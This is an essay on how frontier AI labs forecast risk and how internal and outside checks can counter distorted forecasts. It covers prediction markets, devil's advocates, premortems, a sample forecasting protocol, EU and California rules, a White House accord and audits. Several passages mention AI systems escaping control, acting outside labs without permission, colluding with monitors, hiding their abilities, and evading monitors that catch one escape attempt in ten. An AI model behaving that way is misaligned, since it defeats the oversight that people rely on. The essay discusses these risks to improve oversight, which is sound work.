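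OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it never came close to receiving the promised 20% of computing power and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

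OpenAI's computing pledge was smaller than it sounded. It covered a share of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, not of everything it would buy later. If the company's total doubled every year, the promised amount would equal only 2.5% of it after three years. The pledge was also hard to enforce because it set no yearly amounts. OpenAI could say that most of the computing power would come later, and no one could prove before 2027 that it had broken the pledge.

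OpenAI reportedly refused the team's requests for computing power before it closed the team. It may have spent more on safety elsewhere in the company, and an organization can reasonably close a team that has lost both its leaders. But each request competed with products that would earn money soon, and a forecast about the end of the decade apparently had little influence on those decisions. A fixed quarterly allocation would have forced managers to take computing power away from the team openly, instead of just refusing its requests.

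### A model held back

In April 2026 Anthropic changed a major release because of a warning. It decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Instead, under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

Anthropic's scaling policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so the company was acting on its test results rather than an earlier promise. Several things made this easier than acting on a forecast of catastrophe. The tests measured something the model could already do. Anthropic appeared to be ahead of its rivals, so waiting would prevent a good deal of harm and give defenders time to repair their software. The delay also cost less than a full pause, because Anthropic could keep developing the model and working with important customers.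 Skeptics could add that calling a model too dangerous to sell is very effective advertising.

Epoch AI examined the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic's warning was therefore well founded about exploiting flaws and harder to confirm about finding them. The restriction could still be justified, because an attacker who can exploit known flaws more easily is dangerous even without finding new ones.

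The seven-month lead also limited what the restriction could achieve. If other companies stayed on trend, they would have similar models before the end of the year, so restricting Mythos Preview beyond then would have protected few people. In June, about two months after the restriction began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

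## Safeguards inside an organization

Forecasts about future models are easier to distort than tests of what a model can already do. Organizations have tried several safeguards against this, each suited to a particular problem. A prediction market rewards employees for being right even when their boss disagrees, and a separate forecasting office protects forecasters from planners who want a certain number. Neither does much to correct a mistaken belief that everyone in the organization shares.

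### Internal prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract sells for 54 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 54%. An employee who thinks the real chance is 30% can expect to gain 24 cents on each contract they sell at that price. Markets therefore directly address Prendergast's problem of yes-men, because the gain depends on the outcome and guessing the manager's opinion doesn't help.

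Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three large examples. The version they published in 2015 calls Koch Industries "Firm X".

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | 58 invited employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
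| Main questions | Whether teams would meet quarterly goals | Weekly sales, and which features focus groups would like | Commodity prices, economic figures and politics |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | Recognition only |
| Squared error compared with experts | About 27% lower | About 25% lower | 8–9% lower |

The comparison at Ford is the fairest, because Ford already employed experts to forecast weekly sales and relied on their figures to plan production. But it covers only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and a gap this large would appear about one time in ten if the market and the experts were equally accurate (p = 0.104). Google's result is much less likely to be luck (p = 0.00004), but the "expert" there was usually a product manager who had helped write the market's questions and may not have tried as hard. In Cowgill and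 Zitzewitz's best combination of the two forecasts at Ford, the experts' forecast got about a third of the weight, so Ford would have lost information by relying on the market alone.

Traders in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that when a question had two possible answers, traders gave the one better for Google an average chance of 46%, but it came true only about 20% of the time. New hires were more optimistic than other traders. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they hadn't yet learned that a company's deadlines are goals, not forecasts. Google advised setting goals that teams would meet about 65% of the time.

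Traders were also more optimistic when Google's share price had just risen. A 2% rise was associated with prices for good outcomes that were 3 to 4 points higher, and the effect faded within about two days. Yesterday's share price is very weak evidence about whether a team will finish its software, so mood is the most likely explanation.

People working on a project and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to bet that it would succeed. Long-serving programmers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. Traders with good past results also bet against the optimists, and those who lost money tended to stop trading. By the end of the period, the optimistic bias had essentially disappeared.

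This correction depended on people who knew enough to judge a project but had no stake in it. A frontier lab has plenty of such people to judge a product deadline, but it may have few to judge whether scaling will continue, because skeptics are less likely to have joined. Cowgill and colleagues also found that people who shared an office tended to make similar bets, so a hundred traders may provide far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

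### Why Google's markets lapsed and returned

An internal prediction market can change a decision. Google had missed its goal of hiring a certain senior executive for six quarters in a row, as traders in its market had expected. At a company meeting, one of its leaders described being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and then announced changes to the plan. Google met the goal that quarter. This may be one of the more favorable examples available, since it comes from Cowgill, who helped create the markets before becoming an economist.

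Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after traders forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which they couldn't name, became a famous debacle. The managers may not have wanted anyone to judge their projects so early. Or they may already have known about the problems, in which case the market would mainly have informed everyone else.

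Google's first prediction market ended because its main advocates left the company (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*) and nobody who remained really knew what to do with it (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday*). Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, gave another explanation for why companies make little use of these markets. He said the questions executives most want answered, such as whether an acquisition will go through, are so sensitive that anyone who sees the market price becomes an insider under securities law. Google had avoided running markets on its advertising revenue for this reason.

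Employees started a second market in 2020, when the pandemic made forecasting difficult. By the end of 2021, more than 10,000 of them had made over 175,000 predictions, on subjects including COVID-19 and engineering milestones. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) describes the results as fairly accurate. But the employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives were paying much attention. Employees mostly used the market to work out when they would have to return to the office.

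Yagudin and colleagues advised a lending company against internal prediction markets except in limited cases. They were much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why, but they emphasized that a forecast has almost no value unless it changes a decision. Google, which owns the frontier lab Google DeepMind, has run a large internal market. It is unclear whether anyone used it to forecast dangers from AI, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have described a market of its own.

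Public betting sites have since made internal markets riskier. Early in 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential information on sites such as Polymarket, according to a *WIRED* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. In May, federal prosecutors accused a Google engineer of making $1.2 million on Polymarket by using internal data to bet on search trends. Google said the employee had found the data with a tool available to all staff (Allyn 2026, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*). The betting sites have encouraged people with inside information to trade, on the theory that this makes prices more informative (Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*).

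Dishonest employees could use an accurate internal market to make profitable bets outside the company. Suppose the internal market puts the chance of a March release at 80%, while outsiders are paying 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the release happens that month. Each contract then has an expected profit of 40 cents. An employee with a large outside bet could also mislead colleagues by spending some play money to move the internal price. Koch admitted only a small group to its markets, and a lab could do the same to limit these risks. Koch's markets showed almost no bias, but they covered outside events, where employees had less reason to hope for a particular outcome.

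### Scores, rewards and training

A company could score and train its forecasters without having them trade. The largest test of this approach had discouraging results. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (2025), Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher worked with a payments company to collect 18,060 sales forecasts from 6,594 American businesses between 2019 and 2024. Owners predicted their sales through the payments company over the next three months, and the researchers checked the predictions against the company's records.

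Owners overestimated their sales by 16% on average. When asked, they put their chance of coming within 10% of the result at about 63% on average, but only 18% of the forecasts did. They would have done slightly better by repeating the previous quarter's figure. The researchers then ran four randomized trials.

| What the researchers changed | Forecasts within 10% of the result | Average overestimate |
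|---|---|---|
| Owners looked up their recent sales first | Up 2.0 points, from 17.2% | Down 3.7 points |
| Each extra $100 in the prize for accuracy, up to $400 | Up 0.9 points, from 16.1% | Down 1.9 points |
| Owners made up to ten practice forecasts with feedback | No clear change | No clear change |
| Owners described their best and worst cases first | No clear change | No clear change |

None of the gains lasted until the next survey, usually about six months later. Looking up recent sales took less than a minute and raised an owner's expected winnings by the equivalent of hundreds of dollars an hour, yet owners didn't keep doing it. Owners who made practice forecasts roughly halved their errors by the last exercise, but they then predicted their own sales no better than owners who had never practiced.

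Some of the owners' optimism seems to be voluntary, because their average overestimate almost vanished when they could win more than $200 in prizes. But the squared error barely changed, because average optimism accounted for only about 3% of it. Much of the rest came from errors particular to each owner. Among businesses that made at least eight forecasts, stable differences between businesses explained about 30% of the variation in errors.

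This suggests that scores can be useful even if forecasters learn nothing from them. If a lab's records show that one manager's projects usually finish three months late, readers can add three months to that manager's next projected completion date. Correcting everyone's forecasts for optimism would make a habitually cautious colleague's forecasts worse.

Most of these businesses were tiny, and their owners made one scored forecast about every six months. Training has worked better with people who forecast often. Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6–11% in forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015. Those volunteers answered many questions and saw their scores regularly. A lab's analysts could do the same if the lab gave them enough questions that resolve quickly.

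### Separating forecasters from planners

Training does little to improve the forecasts of someone who needs a particular result. Kondratiev's opponents in 1927 were planners defending their own plan. Finance ministers are in a similar position when they forecast growth, because a high figure lets them promise both lower taxes and a smaller deficit.

In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Frankel published a study of official budget forecasts in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. They overestimated the budget balance by 0.2% of national income one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was worse during booms, when governments tended to assume that the boom would last.

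Frankel also found that a strict rule can make forecasts worse. Countries in the euro area had agreed to limit their deficits to 3% of national income, and their forecasts were even more optimistic than other countries'. A government that expected to break the limit could either cut spending or forecast more growth. A capability threshold creates the same temptation if the lab that promised to act on it also judges whether a model has reached it. Tightening the threshold without changing who judges could therefore produce lower risk estimates instead of better safeguards.

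Chile avoided the problem by having politicians set the budget target while independent expert panels estimated the economy's underlying growth rate and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic on average, even in booms. Chile saved money during the expansion of the 2000s and could afford to spend more in the recession that followed.

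Evidence from one country is weak, but later research supports the same conclusion. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found in 2019 that European countries with independent fiscal councils made more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. The councils may not explain the whole difference, since a government willing to create one may already have been more careful.

Britain went further in 2010 and gave responsibility for the official forecast to a new Office for Budget Responsibility. Ministers still decide on taxes and spending, but they can't choose the growth figure. When the government announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without a forecast from the office, the omission was obvious and added to investors' alarm. A lab could get some of the same protection by requiring a forecast from a separate team before every major release, because the board would notice if an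 executive went ahead without one.

The office's independence didn't prevent it from misjudging productivity. After the 2008 financial crisis, its economists, like many others, kept expecting productivity growth to return to something like its old rate, but it didn't. They lowered their assumption substantially in 2017 and again in November 2025, to 1% a year. Their optimism came from reasoning from a long historical trend, as believers in scaling do, and not from pressure by ministers. A separate forecasting team at a lab would be free of the product managers' deadlines, but if the lab staffed it with its own researchers, the team would probably share their doctrine.

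### Devil's advocates

Some organizations try to challenge a shared belief by assigning someone to argue against it. Experiments suggest that a person who really disagrees is more effective. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that faced a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more original ideas than any of the three versions of devil's advocate they tested. In a related experiment, people who listened to an assigned advocate tended to think of more reasons for what they already believed. They may have felt that they had considered the other side and could now dismiss it.

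Nemeth measured how people thought, not whether their forecasts came true. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that groups usually decided better with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an unchallenged expert. An assigned critic is probably better than none, but a poor substitute for a real skeptic on staff. Claude's critical review in Anthropic's August risk report is assigned dissent, because the company asked for it.

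Israeli military intelligence has run the best-known devil's-advocate unit for about fifty years. Before the October 1973 war, its officers believed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They explained away the preparations they saw, and both countries attacked. The agency then created a small department to challenge its own assessments. The department's nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

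Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, took Israel by surprise again. Intelligence officers had believed that Hamas was deterred and more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting a large war. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the devil's-advocate department had questioned this view in the weeks before the attack. If the reports are right, the department did its job but did not change the minds of the people it advised.

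Sincere dissent has also failed. *The New York Times* reported in late 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an experienced analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised the analyst's work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Nemeth's experiments can't explain the dismissal, because the analyst believed the warning and had excellent evidence. The colonel had the authority to decide what counted as realistic, and no rule required anyone to estimate the likelihood of an attack or say what would raise that estimate.

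A permanent critic's objections also carry little information, because it objects to sound assessments as well as wrong ones. Suppose that one assessment in ten is badly wrong, and that a department objects to all of the wrong ones but also to 95% of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, its objection raises the chance that an assessment is wrong only from 10% to about 10.5%. If another critic objects to 60% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the sound ones, its objection raises the chance to 40%. Executives would soon learn to ignore the first critic, even though it objects to every wrong assessment.

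A lab could keep a devil's advocate useful by asking for a probability along with each objection. An advocate who argues that a model is hiding its abilities might put the probability at only 5% on one occasion and 40% on another. Executives would then know which warning to take more seriously, and the lab could score the advocate like any other forecaster. The advocate should also name a test whose result would differ if the usual view were wrong.

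The surprise of 2023 shows that an organization can create an office to prevent a certain mistake, staff it for decades and still make that mistake. The Israeli department may still have prevented other mistakes that nobody heard about, and one failure in fifty years can't show how often it helped.

### Imagining failure in advance

A team can also hold a "premortem", which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized. All members assume that their project has already failed and write down why. Nobody has to predict failure, so doubters can speak without seeming disloyal. Experiments have found that people think of more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain, and that a premortem lowers their confidence in a plan. These findings don't show that premortems make forecasts more accurate.

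Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, tried something similar for the whole field in July 2026. Writing in a personal capacity in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he assumes that AI has turned out very badly and asks what could have caused it. He considers terrorists or criminals using AI to cause a catastrophe, AI escaping human control, a few people seizing power, and authoritarian countries overtaking democracies. But his best guess is a "hot mess", in which several smaller failures combine.

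In one version, people blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against data centers. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government stops the general release of new models. The most powerful systems remain in use inside the labs and for national security. Outsiders learn what these systems can do only when some of them act outside the labs without permission. China starts its own secret program. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

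No lab would catch this sequence with its list of dangerous abilities, because much of the damage comes from how people react. Barak also shows that a remedy for one failure can make another worse. Restricting the best models to a few trusted users makes misuse harder but gives those users more power over everyone else. A team that studies only misuse would miss that drawback.

Barak's own convictions still influence him after the exercise, and he doesn't pretend otherwise. He thinks that today's models misbehave in ways related to their assigned task and don't secretly pursue goals of their own, so one AI can monitor another with little risk that they will collude. He also worries that fear of AI will end learning by deployment, an approach OpenAI favors too. These views may be correct, but a company would learn more by giving the same exercise to someone who rejects them.

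Imagining failures is more useful for finding questions than for answering them. In the trial by Bloom and colleagues, owners who first thought through their best and worst cases made no better forecasts. Quarterly sales may be a poor test, since few owners miss their target because of something they had never imagined. Still, a lab should take a question from Barak's story, such as "Will the American government block the general release of a new model by the end of 2027?", and have separate forecasters estimate the probability.

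### A protocol for one forecast

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in June 2027. If the model turns out to be very good at hacking, the lab will need stronger security, which takes three months to install. Starting in March would cost $4 million. If the lab waits and then finds that it needs the security after all, the delayed release will cost $20 million. The lab should start in March if:

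probability of needing the security × $20 million > $4 million

The lab should therefore start at any probability above 20%. It has worked out how it would act on a forecast before anyone has made one, so it can't adjust the threshold to suit the result.

The question should be specific enough that even rivals would agree on the result, such as "Before June 1, 2027, will the model solve at least 30 of these 50 hacking exercises without human help?" The lab stores the exercises where the training team can't see them, and fixes the number of attempts and the computing power allowed for each. A referee who made no forecast and doesn't work on the model decides the outcome. If the lab later adopts better exercises, it still runs the old ones, which avoids the trouble Cotra had when METR changed its tasks. If the lab cancels the model, the referee voids the question and records why.

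Five people then send the referee a probability before they discuss it with anyone. Each also writes a few sentences of explanation.

| Forecaster | Private forecast | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance analyst | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Security engineer | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Training researcher | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Safety evaluator | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Head of training | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
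| Average forecast | 39% | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The five can then read one another's reasons and submit second numbers, but the referee keeps the first ones. Without the first numbers, nobody could tell later whether the second reflected five separate opinions or the influence of one confident member.

The average forecast is nearly twice the 20% threshold, so the lab should start installing the security in March. Nobody's estimate is below the threshold, so the lab doesn't need to settle the disagreement between the finance analyst and the head of training before acting.

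Averaging has a guaranteed benefit, because for any set of forecasts:

score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − variance of the forecasts

If the answer is yes, the five individual scores average 0.39, while the average forecast scores 0.37. This gain comes entirely from disagreement, and averaging would have achieved nothing if all five had said 39%. Losing this gain is one measurable disadvantage of hiring only people who agree.

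The referee sends the same page to the chief executive and the board's safety committee at the same time. It lists all five forecasts and the reasons for them, without names or job titles. Managers may attach comments but can't change the numbers, so they can't lower the estimate before it reaches the chief executive and the committee. In June the whole company learns the average forecast and the result, and each forecaster privately receives their own score.

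The lab shouldn't base anyone's pay on that score. Suppose a kind of event happens 30% of the time, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 50%. The first is better, but it would take about 84 independent questions for the expected difference in their average scores to reach twice its standard error. A lab therefore needs a steady supply of questions that resolve soon. Schwarz and Taylor similarly recommend asking about the next quarter before asking about the next year.

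This example is easier than most, because better security doesn't change how well the model hacks. If the question were whether the model will cause an accident, a high forecast might lead the lab to prevent one, which would make the forecast look wrong. In that case, the referee should ask for two probabilities, one if the lab releases the model as planned and one if it adds the safeguard. The lab can score only the forecast for the option it chose.

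The chief executive may still decide to wait. In that case, they should write down their own probability before the tests begin, and the referee should score it along with the other five.

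## Safeguards from outside reviewers and the law

The referee in that example still works for the lab. A chief executive who dislikes the scores can move the referee to another job or end the exercise. Staff who share a doctrine may also never ask the question that would test it. An outside reviewer doesn't depend on the lab for promotion and can compare its forecasts with those of other labs.

### What an outsider depends on

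Reviewers need access to unpublished evidence, or they will mostly repeat the company's own conclusions. They also need the right to publish. Anthropic could have blocked METR's October review, although Anthropic cut nothing from it. If companies can veto reviews, readers see only the ones companies accepted and can't tell how many were blocked.

How reviewers are paid also matters, and the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013 the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements.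 Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants polluted less.

The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pay. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the risk of a catastrophe. But an AI company's tests can be partly repeated, and a reviewer who knows that someone may repeat them has a reason to be careful.

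METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on companies to invite it back, which could make its reviews more lenient than the evidence justifies. A legal right of access would remove that pressure.

Finally, reviewers need some say over which questions they are asked. Someone hired to check whether a lab ran its hacking tests properly can truthfully answer yes, even if the lab's main mistake is its estimate of how soon AI will automate research.

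### The European forecasting duty

Three sets of rules now apply to some or all of the frontier labs.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No, but it is one way to meet duties that are | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |
| Forecast it asks for | When a model will pass the company's highest risk tier so far | No dates, but assessments of catastrophic risk | None |
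| Who reads the results | The EU's AI Office, and the public in summary | The public and a state agency | A committee of the company's board |

None of them requires anybody to go back and score a forecast.

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, which is law. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety chapter, which the European Commission says concerns only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". A company that doesn't sign the code, as Meta chose not to in 2025, has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't meet those requirements up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

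Under the safety chapter, a company divides each risk into tiers, usually levels of AI ability, and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainty. This comes closer than any other current rule to requiring a real forecast from an AI company.

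A bare range, such as "between mid-2027 and the end of 2028", is hard to score because the company hasn't said how likely the range is to be right. If the company instead puts the chance of passing the tier at 20% by June 2027, 50% by December 2027 and 80% by December 2028, anyone with the document can work out a Brier score for each date.

| When a model passes the tier | Scores for the three dates | Average |
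|---|---|---|
| By June 2027 | 0.64, 0.25, 0.04 | 0.31 |
| July to December 2027 | 0.04, 0.25, 0.04 | 0.11 |
| During 2028 | 0.04, 0.25, 0.04 | 0.11 |
| After 2028 | 0.04, 0.25, 0.64 | 0.31 |

The AI Office would learn little from one company's score, since a lab may pass a new tier only every year or two. But the chapter's chairs wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had expected the chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies. If each company gave probabilities for several risks, the AI Office could soon see whether labs generally predicted that dangerous abilities would arrive later than they did.

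The office receives the full document, but the company publishes only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, so the public may never see the estimate. The company also defines the tiers and judges when a model has passed one. The same conflict of interest made the euro area's budget forecasts so optimistic. A lab that had predicted a model would pass a tier in 2028 could make its forecast come true by redefining the tier in 2027, so whoever scores the forecast should use the original definition.

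The chapter also allows companies to use forecasts they produce together. Joint forecasts help much less if all the labs have the same belief about scaling, and an official reading five similar estimates might not realize they came from one shared exercise. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the code's signatories met in July 2026 to discuss model safety and the management of systemic risk. They could use such meetings to agree on a common format in which each company records its own probabilities before seeing the others'.

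### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved, though the law doesn't require it to involve any.

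The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters if labs keep their strongest systems to themselves. Companies must send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public can't obtain the summaries through a records request. They could become a useful series of forecasts if the office asked for probabilities, but the law doesn't require companies to include any.

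SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who publicly calls the risk "low" after reading an internal estimate of 20% may therefore break the law. But if the executive sincerely believes the risk is low because everyone at the company does, the exception probably applies, unless a court finds the belief unreasonable. The law can punish a company for hiding its real forecast, but it has little effect on a forecast that doctrine distorted before anybody wrote it down.

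Companies must follow their published frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause if a model solves 30 of 50 hacking exercises. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring companies to publish and justify any important change to their frameworks within 30 days, so outsiders can see whether a lab relaxed a rule just before a release.

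In a June blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress to turn SB 53 and similar measures from New York and Illinois into federal law that would override state laws (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A single national rule would be simpler to follow, but if Congress passed a weak one, no state could adopt a stricter one.

### Who can blow the whistle

SB 53 addresses one complaint in the 2024 open letter from AI companies' staff. It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The company can't lawfully use a contract, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one, to prevent such a report.

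Large companies must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This directly addresses the distortion that occurred when a chain of managers turned 20% into 4.25%, because the analyst's own words can reach the board.

However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher who trains models or an economist who studies unemployment may fall outside it, though other laws may protect them. It doesn't cover talking to journalists, so Axios's sources could not have relied on it. The "specific and substantial danger" standard is also easier to meet for somebody who has seen a particular test result than for somebody who thinks the company's 5% estimate should be 15%. A lab is more likely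 to overlook such a disagreement in a meeting than to punish anyone for it.

The European chapter counts anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Such a survey could show how widespread the worries that Axios reported are. The chapter gives this only as an example, so a company can comply without running one.

### The White House Accord

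On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. The signatories called them "morally binding", but Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is staying with self-regulation.

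Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

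The companies set no dates until December 3. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) lists what they then agreed to do.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
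| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The last item is only an aim, and it falls on the day the minimum standards are due, so the committee may have little to review. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on time and still have no findings a year later.

The auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Such an assessment might have revealed earlier that Anthropic's search had missed a set of transcripts. But a control can work as intended and still be inadequate. If a lab designs a monitor to catch one escape attempt in ten, and it does, the auditor can truthfully approve it. Whether one in ten is enough depends on how many attempts the lab expects, and the Accord has no provision for checking that forecast.

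It is also unclear what standard an auditor should apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. The federal government has a framework for evaluating models, but Nolan (2026) reported in August that the White House had reviewed it with leading labs while refusing to publish it. Keeping the framework secret may stop companies from training models to pass the evaluation, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether a passing result is meaningful.

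Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the Accord as a step towards a self-regulatory standard, though one that left other questions open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules for its competitors, but the question is fair. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, and failed to stop the fraud that led to Enron's collapse the next year. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors and banning most consulting for the companies they audit, but the Accord has no equivalent of either measure.

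### Internal audit

Companies in other industries have long combined outside checks with internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could work at a lab. A chief audit executive proposes a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it. In principle, the auditors can interview staff and see everything, including incident records, test results, computer logs and code.

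Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels, which go out of date at different speeds.

| Level | An example of what auditors might check | How fast the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether a hacking test reflects what the model can really do | Fast |
| Systems around the model | Whether the logs would show an agent reaching the internet | Moderately |
| Governance | Whether anyone can overrule a decision to delay a release, and who has | Slowly |

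Testing shows what a model did under certain conditions, and an audit can also establish what people in the company did with the result. An auditor could compare the probability an analyst first wrote down with the figure in the board's papers. This would show whether the estimate was lowered before it reached the board, even if the auditor didn't know the true risk. If managers had substantially changed one estimate in ten, a random sample of 30 would include at least one changed estimate 96% of the time, but a sample the managers picked themselves might include none.

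Labs seem to have done little so far to check how they manage risk across the whole company. Gomez and colleagues found outside tests of particular models and security certificates, but little evidence of company-wide checks. The European chapter now expects companies to make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about risk management. It suggests a head of internal audit but leaves the details to the company.

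An annual audit could arrive three releases late, since major models were coming out roughly every 110 days. More frequent audits take time that safety teams would otherwise spend on the models. Gomez and colleagues expect governance to change slowly enough that it can be checked less often, but this may be optimistic given how often Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten their safety policies.

Independence is harder to arrange, because internal auditors may own company shares and may be hired by the same executives who hire believers in scaling. Campos and colleagues want the audit function isolated from peer pressure so that it can challenge decisions. A company could hire outside specialists for most of the work and keep a permanent chief auditor inside, which would protect secrets better than contracting out everything. The board would also need to control the chief auditor's pay and dismissal,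 because an auditor whom the chief executive can fire faces the same pressure as other employees.

### Reviewers who share the doctrine

Outside reviewers' beliefs are not always independent of the labs'. Few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked at a lab, hope to, or have friends at one. Tom Cunningham, for example, moved from OpenAI to METR. Even economists with no connection to a lab were as wrong as the machine-learning specialists about how much AI would help the programmers in METR's early-2025 study.

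Adding more reviewers from the same circle achieves surprisingly little. If n reviewers are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is as good as that of this many independent reviewers:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. Three reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth 2.5 independent ones. A lab would therefore gain more from a few people with different backgrounds, such as an aviation engineer or an insurance underwriter, than from a large panel of AI safety researchers.

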